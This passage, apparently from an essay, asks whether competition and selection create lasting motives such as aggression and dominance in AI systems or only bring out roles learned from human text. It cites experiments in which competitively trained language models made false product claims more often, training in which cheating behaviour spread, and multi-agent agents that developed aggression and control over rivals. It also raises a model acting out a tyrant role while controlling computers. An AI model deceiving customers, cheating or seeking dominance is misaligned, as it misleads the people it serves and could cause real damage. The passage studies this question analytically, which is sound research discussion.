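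Nobody selected these models for how well they did in the simulated world, so competition there can't have created the aggression. It must have come from their earlier training, the instructions, or both. The experiment is therefore evidence that a drive-like pattern can appear in a machine that natural selection didn't make, but it isn't evidence that breeding a machine in contests creates one.

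El and Zou's design rules out more, because they compared each model with itself before the competitive training. Both versions had learned from the same human text, so that text alone can't explain why the trained version made false claims more often. But the models could still have learned to make such claims from the text. They already misrepresented some products before this training, which may have made an existing kind of pitch more common, as Belyaev's breeding did with calm foxes. Similarly, both versions of the model in the Anthropic comparison had learned how cheats and villains behave, and the instructions during training affected how much of that behaviour spread.

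A language model can already describe threats, alliances and blackmail, so if we selected one for dominance, we should expect dominant behaviour to appear much faster than it did in Sims's creatures. It would also be harder to tell whether selection had created a motive or only brought out a role the model could already play.

A model that only imitates a tyrant while controlling real computers could do as much damage as one that wants to be a tyrant, at least until something makes it drop the role. A lasting motive should persist over time, across situations and through changes in wording, whereas a role might change with one sentence of instructions, as GPT-4o's behaviour seemed to.

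The agents in Gathering, hide-and-seek and Rachum's contests avoid the objection because they learned without human text. They still developed aggression, control over rivals and stable ranks, so none of these depends on imitating people. But these agents were much simpler than a language model, and their rewards explain their behavior fairly well. An experimenter could produce a more complex agent that has never seen human writing by breeding a large network from random weights in contests. Sarkar and colleagues bred their language model from scratch, so the method exists, but their model learned from text. Nobody knows whether a network could learn enough from contests alone to have motives worth testing.
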